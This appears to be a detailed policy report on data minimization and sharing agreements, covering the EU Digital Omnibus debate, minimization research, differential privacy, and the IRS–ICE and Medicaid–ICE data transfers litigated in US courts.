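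The June draft does not go as far as noyb fears. Its preamble allows legitimate interest "where appropriate" and leaves the GDPR's other principles in force, which would include purpose limitation. A company with old customer data would have a legal ground for training on it but would still need to show that training was compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. noyb's worry is still reasonable, because judges might well be reluctant to find training incompatible once the legislature had endorsed AI development by name.

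The insurer would gain little from the June draft, which directs public authorities to other legal grounds. The draft's exception for health data and other sensitive data applies when such data ends up in a training set by accident, but not when the developer needs it, as it would to train a model on medical claims. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides, lists the scope of this exception among the points the data protection authorities wanted clarified.

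Parliament appears more protective than the Commission. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that largely keeps the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). That draft may change a good deal. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and the rules for electronic communications.

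### The argument over easier reuse

Supporters of reform want more certainty and more room for AI. In *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, the law firm Noerr describes the data rules as crucial to Europe's appeal to businesses and calls for real changes that don't stifle innovation early on. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, criticizes the Council for moving much of the reform into preambles and EDPB guidance. Preambles can influence how courts read a law, but they are not binding as its articles are.

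The five-factor test gives a cautious controller a reason to refuse. The insurer may face a fine and angry members if it wrongly approves the hospital's study, but no regulator will penalize it for wrongly refusing, even though patients may lose the benefit of the research. A firm rule in favor of research would correct some of this imbalance.

noyb replies that looser rules would mostly help the largest American companies, because few European firms have as much data or capital. That is an argument about who benefits, and it applies more to AI training by online platforms than to hospital research. A more general objection is that certainty for the controller comes at the expense of people who cannot take their data back. Under an automatic rule, nobody would have to consider whether the insurer's members could have expected the new use.

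The two sides are partly arguing about different cases. Guidance with worked examples could make the test more predictable for hospitals without changing the law for platforms. Such guidance would do little for a company that wants to train a general-purpose model on everything its customers have written, because the company's problem is the weak link between the original purpose and the new one.

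## Reducing the data before it is shared

An insurer that has decided it may share its claims records still has to decide how much of them to send. Data minimization, unlike purpose statements and sharing agreements, doesn't depend on the recipient keeping its promises. A fraud unit cannot lose diagnosis codes it never received, or pass them to the police, whatever its staff intend or a later law allows. The insurer still has the codes, so the police can ask the insurer for them.

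The earlier someone reduces the data, the fewer people its subjects have to trust. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of minimization in machine learning, that reducing data before it leaves its source often protects against everyone who handles it later. A technique that acts only on the finished model relies on everyone who handled the data earlier being trustworthy.

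### Ways to send less

The simplest choice is to send records on fewer people. A unit looking for implausible billing could ask only for claims from the busiest clinics. This fully protects the members whose records are not sent but gives the others no protection.

The insurer can also send fewer fields. Models often need fewer than their builders expect. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović et al., 2023) notes that the Norwegian tax authority reported using only 30 of the 500 variables it had considered for a system that detects tax errors.

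An organization can keep a field but make it less detailed, for example by giving the month of a treatment instead of the date. Staab and colleagues describe a tax agency that collected the citizenship of childcare benefit applicants for use in a fraud model and was fined €2.75 million. Knowing whether each applicant was a resident would have worked just as well.

How the insurer groups the values matters as much as how many groups it makes. Suppose a medical test has four possible results, and the first two mean that the patient needs medication. Merging the first result with the second, and the third with the fourth, still reveals who needs medication. Merging the first with the fourth, and the second with the third, hides it, although both schemes turn four values into two. (The second scheme also makes the field useless to a model that predicts who needs medication.)

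*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) explains that shorter retention lowers the risk of a breach, because stored data can leak. But once the insurer has sent a file, it has to rely on the recipient's promise to delete it. Sending two years of claims instead of ten avoids that problem for the other eight years. Deletion can also destroy evidence. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026) proposes that organizations keep enough information about each exchange for an auditor to judge whether it was appropriate, including how well they minimized the data.

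Often the recipient needs only the answer to a question, not a whole file. The fraud unit could ask which clinics billed for more than 24 hours of work in a day and receive just a list of them. *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022) describes limiting the data separately for each query and recipient, so that a university research group might see more detail than an insurance company. Even a limited answer can do harm, as when American immigration authorities submitted names to the tax agency and got back the addresses they needed to find people.

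Finally, the insurer could run the fraud unit's training code on its own machines and hand over only the model. In federated learning, several data holders each train on their own records and send model updates to a server, which combines them. Staab and colleagues (2023) warn that attackers have reconstructed full records from such updates. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a processor, can protect the computation, but the recipient still gets a model that it could use for another purpose.

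### How much data models need

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) describes early experiments with film ratings from about 2,500 users of the site MovieLens. A recommender received all the ratings from 70% of the users and only a few from each of the others. When it received seven random ratings from each of the others, which meant withholding 90% of their available ratings on average, the root-mean-square error of the more robust algorithm rose from 0.818 to 0.843, on a rating scale from 0.5 to 5.

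Although the average loss was small, some individuals had large losses, and the user characteristics that Biega and colleagues tested did little to explain who lost most. The smaller profiles also didn't make people anonymous. When seven random ratings were left, fewer than two of them were enough, on average, to distinguish a user from everyone else in the dataset.

*What Data is Really Necessary?* (Leysen, Favier and Goethals, 2025) looked for the smallest part of each user's history that would preserve a chosen share of recommendation quality. The study tested two models on film and music datasets. To keep 98% of the quality, the stronger model needed between 49.3% and 67.3% of the histories, depending on the dataset, and the weaker one needed between 15.5% and 49.1%. To keep all of the quality, the stronger model needed at least 97.8%.

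For the stronger model, a two-point difference in the target therefore determines whether roughly a third to a half of the data can be removed, or almost none. Leysen and colleagues conclude that such technical choices make the legal rule hard to enforce consistently. The amount of data the model needed also varied widely among users with similar amounts of history. Because the method starts from the full history, it can reduce what a company shares or keeps, but not what it collects.

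Staab and colleagues' 2023 experiments are closer to the insurer's problem, because they used tables of personal attributes. One used American census data to predict whether someone had a job. Their method builds a decision tree and scores each split on how well it predicts the outcome and how little it reveals about personal attributes. It then merges any values that the tree never separates.

The method reduced 196 possible values across 16 fields to 34 groups. Ten fields, including race and ancestry, were unnecessary, and everyone aged 20 to 63 fell into one age group. The error rate rose by only one percentage point, though that average doesn't show whether accuracy fell more for some groups of people than for others. An attacker trying to recover the original values did only slightly better than someone who always guessed the most common value.

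In a similar version with 33 groups, an attacker could still single out 44 of the 223,531 people because each had a unique combination of values. Attackers also did better with two differently coarsened copies of the data than with either alone, which matters if the insurer prepares one version for the fraud unit and another for the police. However, designing the groups required full detail on only about 3% of the records, so the insurer could work out the groups on a small sample and collect or send coarse values for everyone else.

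In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) removed individual entries instead of whole rows or columns. This let them cut a dataset on 11,162 bank customers to 18.75% of its size with a 2% drop in accuracy, and to 6.25% with a 5% drop. When they ran the same algorithm five times, no two of the resulting datasets shared more than about a quarter of the data they kept. A company that calls its selection of data "necessary" could therefore often have selected quite different data.

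Removing more data did not improve privacy proportionally. On a second dataset, of handwritten digits, Ganesh and colleagues could still match most records to their originals after removing about 80% of the data. Dropping whole fields did little to prevent such matching in either dataset, while dropping people at random worked well. The test was severe because the simulated attacker already had the complete original records. When the researchers also prioritized removing the most distinctive fields, the matching risk on the digits fell by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) also measures privacy leakage alongside performance, in software that looks for unusual events in video.

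Staff may also paste personal records into a language model. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, started with heavily redacted prompts and restored details until the answer was as good as the one from the original prompt. On everyday prompts, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details, compared with 19.3% for a very small model. But models asked to choose in advance which details to hide tended to leave in more than necessary, so an investigator should not rely on the model to decide which of a member's details to include.

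### Why deleting a field may not delete the fact

Suppose 10% of the insurer's 1,000,000 members have had treatment for addiction. The insurer deletes the diagnosis column, but a pattern in the prescriptions flags 80% of these members and 5% of everyone else.

| | Had treatment | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the pattern | 80,000 | 45,000 | 125,000 |

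Of the 125,000 flagged members, 80,000 (64%) have had the treatment. Before looking at the prescriptions, the recipient could say only that any given member had a 10% chance of having had it. Deleting the column protects the 20,000 treated members whom the pattern misses, but it also exposes the 45,000 flagged members who have not had the treatment to a false suspicion that the column would have corrected.

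A second clue can make the inference much stronger. If appointment dates flag people at the same rates as prescriptions do, and independently of them, 64,000 treated members and 2,250 others match both clues, so about 97% of those matches are correct. Rare facts are harder to infer. If only 1% of members had had the treatment, prescriptions alone would flag 57,500 people, of whom about 14% would have had it.

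Before sharing the data, the insurer can check whether the deleted column can be inferred from the remaining ones by training a model to predict it. If the model succeeds, the insurer also has to coarsen or remove the columns that made the prediction possible, which may erase some of the patterns the fraud unit wanted.

### Pseudonymized data after *EDPS v SRB*

A pseudonymized file can contain everything except the names. The EU's Court of Justice considered the legal status of such files in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to Deloitte, an auditing and advisory firm. Each comment was labeled with a random code, and Deloitte had no access to the data linking the codes to names.

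Some of the people complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte. The EDPS found in their favor, but the EU's General Court annulled its decision. The Court of Justice then set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back, according to the CJEU press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

The Court of Justice held that pseudonymized data is not always personal data for everyone. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, draws from the judgment two conditions for treating data as non-personal for a recipient. The recipient must be unable to undo the coding, and the coding must also prevent the recipient from identifying people in other ways, such as by cross-checking. The hospital researcher who wants coded prescription records might fail the second condition, because someone at the hospital could match treatment dates against its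 own patient files and recover the names of patients it had treated.

The SRB's duty to inform people did not depend on what Deloitte could see. The court assessed that duty from the SRB's point of view at the time of collection, when the SRB could identify the people concerned. By the same reasoning, the insurer would have to tell its members about the researcher even if the researcher could identify nobody. (The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but its definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's.)

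Under the ruling, if a file is not personal data in the recipient's hands, the GDPR does not stop the recipient from using it for another purpose. Stalla-Bourdillon expects that senders will probably need contracts requiring access controls and purpose limits to keep the data anonymous. With such a contract, the insurer would again be relying on the recipient's promise.

The Commission's narrower definition of personal data in the Digital Omnibus, which the Council rejected, reflected its own interpretation of this ruling, according to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (2026). In July the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymization, which were open for comments until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). William Fry's *The EDPBs Anonymisation Standard* lists "no inference" among the draft's criteria, meaning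 that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion. A 64% chance that a particular member has had addiction treatment might well count as one. Data that fails a criterion may still count as anonymous, depending on further analysis of whether someone could identify people in practice.

### What differential privacy bounds

Even totals can reveal information about individuals. Suppose the police ask how many members in a district have had addiction treatment, and the insurer answers 812. They ask again, excluding anyone born on a certain date, and the answer is 811. If only one member in the district was born on that date, the police now know that this person had the treatment.

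Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding random noise. A randomized method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε gives more protection. If ε is 0.1, including a member's record can make any output at most about 1.11 times as likely. For a count, the insurer can achieve this by adding noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε, so the answer here is off by ten on average. The total of 812 remains useful, but the noise hides the difference of one. The protection weakens as the police ask more questions. Ten such answers together have an ε of 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7.

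Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a member from having that member's record in the data, but not what they can learn from everyone else's records. A differentially private study could still show which prescription pattern indicates addiction, and the police could apply that pattern to any member whose prescriptions they obtained, even one who was never in the study. Differential privacy also doesn't limit what the police do with the result.

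Developers usually make training differentially private by adding noise to the updates that adjust the model. Staab and colleagues (2023) note that this does not protect the privacy of new people whose data the finished model processes. According to the 2025 survey, differentially private training also needs more data than ordinary training to reach the same performance, so it can encourage a company to collect more.

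The loss of accuracy may also be uneven. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) reviews several studies in which differentially private training reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others. One later study found that developers can avoid this by tuning the training settings for privacy. However, it measured how well models ranked people rather than overall accuracy, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier results.

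### Accuracy and bias testing

Minimization can make a model worse. The one-percentage-point rise in error in Staab and colleagues' experiment would mean 10,000 more mistakes across a million members. Biega and colleagues think it plausible that members of minorities would have to provide more data than others to get equally good results, because the model has fewer similar people to learn from. They did not test this on demographic groups.

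Article 5 requires data to be adequate as well as limited. As Biega and colleagues point out, adequacy may sometimes call for more data, particularly about underrepresented groups. The insurer therefore doesn't have to accept a useless model. Before it starts removing fields, it should decide how much accuracy it can accept losing, overall and for each group. Otherwise the fraud unit can call any field necessary by pointing to a tiny improvement in accuracy.

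Reducing the data can make bias testing harder. If the insurer removes ethnicity from the records, the fraud unit cannot check whether its model flags one ethnic group more often than others. The model may still discriminate, because addresses and other fields can indicate ethnicity.

But a test does not require everyone's ethnicity, and the fraud unit doesn't need to see it. A separate team could collect it from a random sample of 50,000 members, and the other 950,000 would not have to disclose anything. The sample would include about 5,000 people from a group that makes up a tenth of the membership. If the model flagged 3% of that group and 2% of everyone else, the difference would be about four times its standard error, which is clear enough to act on.

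This works less well for small groups. A group of 1,000 members would have only about 50 people in the sample, and at a rate of 3% the model would flag one or two of them. To test for bias against that group, the insurer would need to identify nearly everyone in it.

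## Agreements between government agencies: two American cases

However much the insurer trims its claims records before sending them, it then depends on what the recipient has agreed to do with them. Public bodies usually write these terms into a sharing agreement, which American agencies often call a memorandum of understanding.

### What a sharing agreement must settle

Most agreements need to settle eight matters. The examples below are terms the insurer might set if the police wanted prescription records to investigate people who sell painkillers.

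| Matter | Question to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Which law lets the sender disclose this data to this recipient? | The section of the health insurance statute that covers criminal inquiries |
| Purpose | Which use may the recipient make of the data? | Investigating named suspects for drug dealing, with no general searches |
| Recipients | Who may open the data? | The detectives assigned to the case |
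| Matching | What must agree before a record counts as the right person's? | Name, date of birth and membership number |
| Onward sharing | Who else may receive it, including contractors? | The prosecutor |
| Retention | When must the recipient delete it, and from where? | 90 days after the case closes, including email attachments |
| Audit | Who checks, and what can they see? | The insurer's auditor reads the police search log every quarter |
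| Remedy | What happens after a breach? | The police report it within three days, and the insurer stops sending data |

The matching rule determines whose records an organization discloses. If the police ask an insurer about a J. Smith and the insurer matches on the name alone, it may send the records of forty people.

An agreement can only record the legal authority the parties rely on, such as a statute or, in the United States, a published routine use, and cannot create that authority.

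The sender also has to know which agreements it has made. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, has no complete list. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS. Its report *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements* (2026) counts 1,124 agreements that give outside bodies tax data. Thirty were missing from the agency's main library because other offices had made them without telling the privacy division. The procurement office could not list the contracts that give companies tax data.

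### The case against information silos

In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, which was meant to remove barriers to federal employees' access to government data and to promote sharing between agencies. An information silo is a store of records that other agencies cannot readily use. The argument for eliminating silos is that they make agencies duplicate each other's work and miss overpayments and fraud.

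That argument is strong. A pension office will keep paying a dead man if his death is recorded only at another agency. If a clinic bills two public insurers for the same twelve hours, each insurer sees a bill that looks normal. Agreements already let other agencies use tax data to work out Social Security benefits and eligibility for student aid, which presumably saves applicants some paperwork.

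But in all these cases, an agency checks a payment that somebody has asked for. In the two cases below, immigration authorities wanted addresses so they could find people. The benefits of catching a double-billing clinic do not show that sharing addresses for that purpose is worthwhile. Congress also created some silos deliberately, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

### Section 6103 and the IRS–ICE agreement

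Congress adopted section 6103 of the tax code in 1976, after Watergate and the Nixon White House's attempts to harass people on its "enemies list." The section makes tax returns, and the information the IRS draws from them, confidential unless an exception applies.

Under one exception, section 6103(i)(2), the IRS may give some information to federal officers who are "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. They may use it solely for that investigation. Their agency must ask in writing and supply:

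- the taxpayer's name and address;
- the tax periods concerned;
- the legal authority for the investigation;
- the specific reason the information is or may be relevant.

An agency that wants someone's address from the IRS must therefore supply one. The request can still be useful because the IRS may have a newer address, and the requirement makes it harder to ask about someone the investigators can barely identify. For years, however, the IRS's own manual treated requests for addresses alone as invalid.

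That changed in April 2025, when the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed an agreement on behalf of the IRS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The opinion by Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, quotes the agreement's main clauses. For each person, ICE would supply everything the statute requires, plus the date and case number of the removal order and the identities of the officers working on the case. The IRS would review every request for "completeness and validity" and return any that were incomplete or invalid. The crime under investigation would usually be failure to leave the country after a final removal order.

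As written, this was a fairly good agreement. It named the legal authority, the purpose and the recipients, and it made the IRS responsible for refusing bad requests.

### How the IRS matched the records

On June 27, 2025, ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. By early August, the IRS had provided 47,289 addresses, or 3.7% of those requested. The IRS had automated the review because of the number of records.

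The IRS used a matching script, not AI. No one had trained a model, and the script did not predict anything about anyone. It compared fields according to fixed rules:

1. It checked that ICE's address field was not blank and contained a five- or nine-digit number, which might be a ZIP code, the American postal code.
2. If ICE had supplied a taxpayer number, the script compared the name and number with IRS records. If they matched, the IRS released its last known address without comparing it with ICE's.
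3. If ICE had supplied no taxpayer number, both the name and the address had to match exactly.

According to TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), the script accepted 99999 and 00000 as ZIP codes. An entry reading "failed to provide" could pass if the right number of digits followed it, and an address with no ZIP code could pass if the house number had five digits. The script could therefore release the address of someone for whom ICE had supplied no usable address. It could also withhold an address because of a period, since the exact comparison did not match "AVE." with "AVE".

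Checking ZIP codes against a list of real ones would have caught 99999, but not an entry with a real ZIP code and no street address. The larger fault was that the script never compared addresses when it had a taxpayer number.

The IRS also sent the data before ICE had fixed all the security problems found in a November 2023 IRS review of its safeguards for tax data. TIGTA's published report blacks out the number and subject of the unresolved findings. ICE missed three deadlines to submit a plan for correcting the problems. The plan it filed in July 2025 had no completion dates, and as of May 2026 ICE had not provided the update due that January.

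In the July plan, ICE said it had told staff to view tax data through prosecutors or work jointly with an IRS agent, rather than receive the data directly. TIGTA could not verify this. The government later told a judge that one ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses, which seems inconsistent with that advice.

### Under 5%, or more than 40,000

TIGTA raised the matching problem with the IRS in November and December 2025. The IRS checked the records by hand, confirmed the problem and notified DHS in January. In a court declaration on February 11, 2026, the IRS's chief risk and control officer, Dottie Romo, estimated that ICE had supplied potentially incomplete or insufficient addresses in less than 5% of the 47,289 cases, or at most about 2,360.

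Two weeks later, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken section 6103 "approximately 42,695 times" (quoted in Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times*, 2026), or in 90.3% of the disclosures.

The two figures measure different things. Romo estimated how often ICE's address was visibly defective. Kollar-Kotelly counted every address that the IRS had released on the strength of a name and taxpayer number, because in none of those cases had it confirmed that ICE supplied the taxpayer's address. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) sets out the two matching methods behind the figures. Three invented records show the difference:

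| What ICE supplied | What the script matched | Defective address under Romo's measure? | Violation under the judge's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, taxpayer number, full street address | Name and number | No | Yes |
| Name, taxpayer number, "unknown, TX 99999" | Name and number | Yes | Yes |
| Name, full street address | Name and address | No | No |

The judge's figure is the relevant one for compliance with the statute, because an official who approves requests without reading them has not checked them, even if most turn out to be complete. Neither figure measures how many addresses belonged to the wrong person. A name and taxpayer number together probably identify the right person most of the time, but the IRS skipped a check that might have caught some of the mismatches.

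### What the appeals panels decided

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the tax data in two separate lawsuits in 2026. On February 24 it refused to block the agreement, and on September 8 it upheld an order blocking the procedure the IRS had used to carry out the agreement. Both rulings were preliminary, so they concern which side is likely to win.

In the February case, Edwards concluded from the wording of section 6103(i)(2) that the IRS may disclose addresses in response to a valid request. The section excludes information that taxpayers themselves supply, but it also states that a taxpayer's identity, which includes the address, does not count as such information. The groups suing had argued that Congress never meant the exception for mass requests, but the panel found no such limit in the text. The panel expressly left open whether the agencies' later actions were legal.

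The panel also treated the agreement as a nonbinding policy statement "without legal effect," so the groups could enforce the statute but not the agreement's promises of careful review.

By September the court had the details of the script, and it identified at least two likely violations. The procedure did not require ICE to supply any address for the taxpayer, and it did not limit disclosure to officers personally and directly engaged in the investigation. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). At oral argument, the government's lawyer had agreed that the way the IRS shared the data did not comply with section 6103 (Bloomberg Government, *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*).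 He called it an error that did not reflect the policy.

The limit on recipients may be more important, because it restricts the size of a request even though the statute sets no maximum. If one officer could personally pursue 100 people, 1.28 million investigations would need 12,800 officers. The government replied that an officer can be directly engaged in an investigation that begins with a broad look at agency data. Under that reading, the limit would restrict very little. The district court instead held that it excludes someone who merely relays the information.

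The agreement bound nobody, but it had one legal use. It gave the judges on the September panel a written standard against which to compare the script. They could review the procedure as a final agency action because it departed from the agreement's terms.

The IRS may now share this data with ICE only if it strictly complies with the statute and gives the court advance notice. It may file that notice under seal. The panel also warned that officials who willfully disclose tax data face "steep civil and criminal consequences" (quoted in FedScoop, *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, 2026).

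None of this retrieves the addresses already sent, but on February 5, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred ICE and DHS from viewing, copying or using them. The government appealed. At the hearing in October, appeals judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. They do not appear to have ruled yet.

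### The Medicaid records

Medicaid's records contain addresses too, along with extensive health information. People without lawful immigration status generally cannot get full coverage, but the program pays for some of their emergency care, so they appear in the data. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, notes that the program had explicitly told people enrolling that immigration authorities would not use their information. The institute expects that fear of enforcement may now keep immigrants and their citizen relatives from seeing doctors.

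In July 2025 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for Medicaid, agreed to share its records with ICE. A group of states had sued at the start of that month to stop Medicaid data from going to immigration authorities. On August 12, Judge Vince Chhabria in California temporarily barred the sharing of data from 20 states for immigration enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE* (2025).

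Chhabria objected that the health department and DHS had abruptly dropped their earlier policy without a reasoned explanation, but he did not rule out sharing altogether. The health department published a notice of its new policy in November, and on December 29 he allowed part of it.

Under the December order, CMS could give ICE six facts about people living in the country unlawfully: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID. Judge Chhabria blocked CMS from sharing any other data from the states that had sued. The government had promised to send only the "minimum required information," but its policy allowed CMS to share more. Chhabria found it "totally unclear" what the extra information would be or why ICE would need it, according to Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025).

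The judge had in effect written the missing terms of a sharing agreement. The six fields were easy to check. Deciding whose records CMS could send was harder because that required separating people by immigration status, and the parties disagreed about how to classify some groups.

The new order took effect on January 6, 2026. The next day CMS sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another dataset, on refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens. The states spent more than two months trying to find out whose records ICE had received.

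At a hearing on April 30, the government agreed to pause its use of data from the states, which by then numbered 22, Adlin (2026) reported in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*. Chhabria warned that if the government could not be careful enough with the information, it could not use it. In late May, after officials admitted that the January transfers had gone beyond his order, he temporarily halted the sharing. ICE was to delete the data it should not have received.

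Further problems came out in July, which NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) describes:

- CMS had accidentally sent ICE the same file of millions again, while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. An ICE official, Alberto Briseno, declared that staff had deleted the new copy and had not used it for law enforcement.
- A day later, a broader search found that half a dozen ICE users still had the January file. Briseno knew of no more copies but wrote that it was technically difficult to guarantee that ICE had found every version.
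- ICE had also passed the January data to Palantir, a company that makes data analysis software. The states made this public in a court filing on July 16.

When the states asked how the government had made sure that Palantir deleted the data, officials answered that ICE had shared it in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer in the chat. Deleting a file from a chat does not delete copies that people have downloaded. Palantir told NPR that it had deleted the data on the government's instructions, and that its employees use customers' data only to help integrate and analyze it.

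The states argued that an agency unable to find the Medicaid records it already held should not receive more. The government asked Chhabria to let ICE have data on more groups, potentially everyone without citizenship, permanent residence or another permanent status. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he told the two sides to agree on the scope of his order because he was unsure how it should apply to people who were brought to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation. That question still appeared open in early December 2026.

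### Did the data reach ELITE?

Palantir runs an app called ELITE, which shows ICE agents the addresses of noncitizens who may be subject to deportation. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that ELITE receives addresses from the health department, among other sources, and gives each one a score for how likely it is to be current. ELITE serves the same function as an AI decision system, although it is unclear from public descriptions whether a trained model produces the score.

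There is no public evidence that the January Medicaid file or the IRS addresses changed what ELITE showed an agent. The health department could lawfully share some addresses, so Medicaid data in the app may not have come from the improper transfer. Palantir staff received the January file, but they may not have loaded it. ICE had the tax data for about six months before the Massachusetts judge barred its use, and what ICE did with it in that time is not publicly known.

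The possibility is still worth taking seriously because such an app needs addresses. An agent looking at a map would have no reason to ask whether an address came from a tax return or a hospital bill. Unless the software recorded the source of each address, no one could later remove only the ones that ICE should not have had.

### Which terms held, and who found out

| Matter | Tax records | Medicaid records |
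|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Held: the IRS may disclose addresses on a valid request | Held provisionally for six facts about people without lawful status |
| Purpose | One main crime, but no limit on the number of people | Immigration enforcement, which the program had told people was excluded |
| Recipients | Failed: one ICE employee received everything | ICE could receive some records but got millions outside the order |
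| Matching | Failed: the script did not check addresses properly | Failed: the data included citizens and legal residents |
| Onward sharing | No publicly known breach | Failed: ICE gave Palantir data it should not have had |
| Retention | A court barred use, but the addresses had already gone | Failed: copies survived the first deletion |
| Audit | The IRS knew of security problems and sent the data anyway | ICE could not be sure where all the copies were |
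| Remedy | Court orders stopped further sharing and use | A court order paused sharing, but CMS sent the file again |

A judge could apply most of the terms that held by reading a document, whereas the terms that failed needed someone to act on each record or copy, for example by comparing an address or finding a file on a colleague's computer. Someone would still have had to do this under a better purpose statement or a clearer statute.

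Outsiders exposed most of the failures. In the tax case, several groups sued, and in November 2025 the judge in one of the lawsuits found that the IRS had not checked ICE's addresses. TIGTA separately showed how the script had let bad addresses through. In the Medicaid case, the states' questions and court filings revealed the improper transfer and Palantir's involvement. ICE found the surviving copies itself, but only after the second accidental transfer prompted it to look.

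## Conditions on intelligence shared with foreign services

In the tax and Medicaid cases, outsiders could demand answers from the agencies. When an intelligence service gives data to a foreign service, usually no court or auditor has authority over both. The supplier can attach conditions, but it relies mostly on the recipient to follow them and to admit any breach.

### The tools and whom they protect

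| Tool | What it requires | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat | The recipient keeps to a written condition on who may see a piece of intelligence and what they may use it for | The supplier's sources and plans |
| Originator control | The recipient gets the supplier's consent before passing the intelligence on or putting it to a new use | The supplier's say over its own material |
| Third-party rule | The recipient gives nothing to another country or outside body without consent | Sources, and the supplier's relations with other countries |
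| Release marking | Staff show the document only to the countries listed on it | Sources and methods |
| Assurance | The recipient promises to use the intelligence lawfully, for example not to torture anyone | The people described, and the supplier's own legal position |

The tools overlap, since the third-party rule is originator control applied to outsiders. A release marking is short enough to fit at the top of a page. For example, "REL TO USA, ISR" means that staff may show the document only to Americans and Israelis.

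The Just Security essay *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* explains that caveats exist to protect sensitive sources and methods. Suppose a service learns from a phone tap that a courier will cross a border on Tuesday, and shares this with a foreign service. If the recipient arrests him at once, his employers may guess that someone was listening. A caveat against arresting him without the supplier's consent protects the tap. It also protects the courier, but this is a side effect that ends once the supplier agrees to the arrest.

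These rules can work against the people the data describes, because a government may treat its own parliament as an outsider. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court allowed the government to withhold a list of search terms from a parliamentary inquiry. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the terms to German intelligence and had not agreed to their release. The inquiry therefore could not check for itself whom German intelligence had helped the NSA monitor.

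McBrien (2023), in *U.S. Intelligence Sharing With Israel Deserves the Same Scrutiny as Arms Transfers*, explains that American agencies are supposed to review whether sharing intelligence is legal before they do it, and that they usually rely on the recipient's assurances about how it will be used. In December 2023, two months into the war in Gaza, nobody he had interviewed knew of any new assurances from Israel. The existing ones came from agreements made many years earlier, so they were weak evidence of how the Israeli army would behave during the war.

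### The NSA's agreement with Israel

Few sharing agreements between intelligence services are public. In 2013, *The Guardian* published one from the files Edward Snowden leaked, the NSA's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Israel's signals intelligence unit. The memorandum covers raw intercepts, meaning unreviewed messages, calls and records of who contacted whom.

American minimization procedures limit what agencies may keep and pass on about US persons, who are mainly citizens and permanent residents. The NSA sent Israel some data to which it had not applied these procedures, so the Israeli unit had to do that work itself. The unit agreed to:

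- not use the data or NSA equipment to target US persons intentionally;
- limit access to cleared and trained staff, who could include members of other Israeli services;
- hide the identities of US persons in anything it sent outside the unit, and release those identities only with the NSA's written permission;
- keep files containing the hidden identities for no more than one year;
- destroy any communication to or from a US government official as soon as it recognized one;
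- tell the NSA immediately when it found a US person in the data, report on such cases every quarter, and list all violations once a year.

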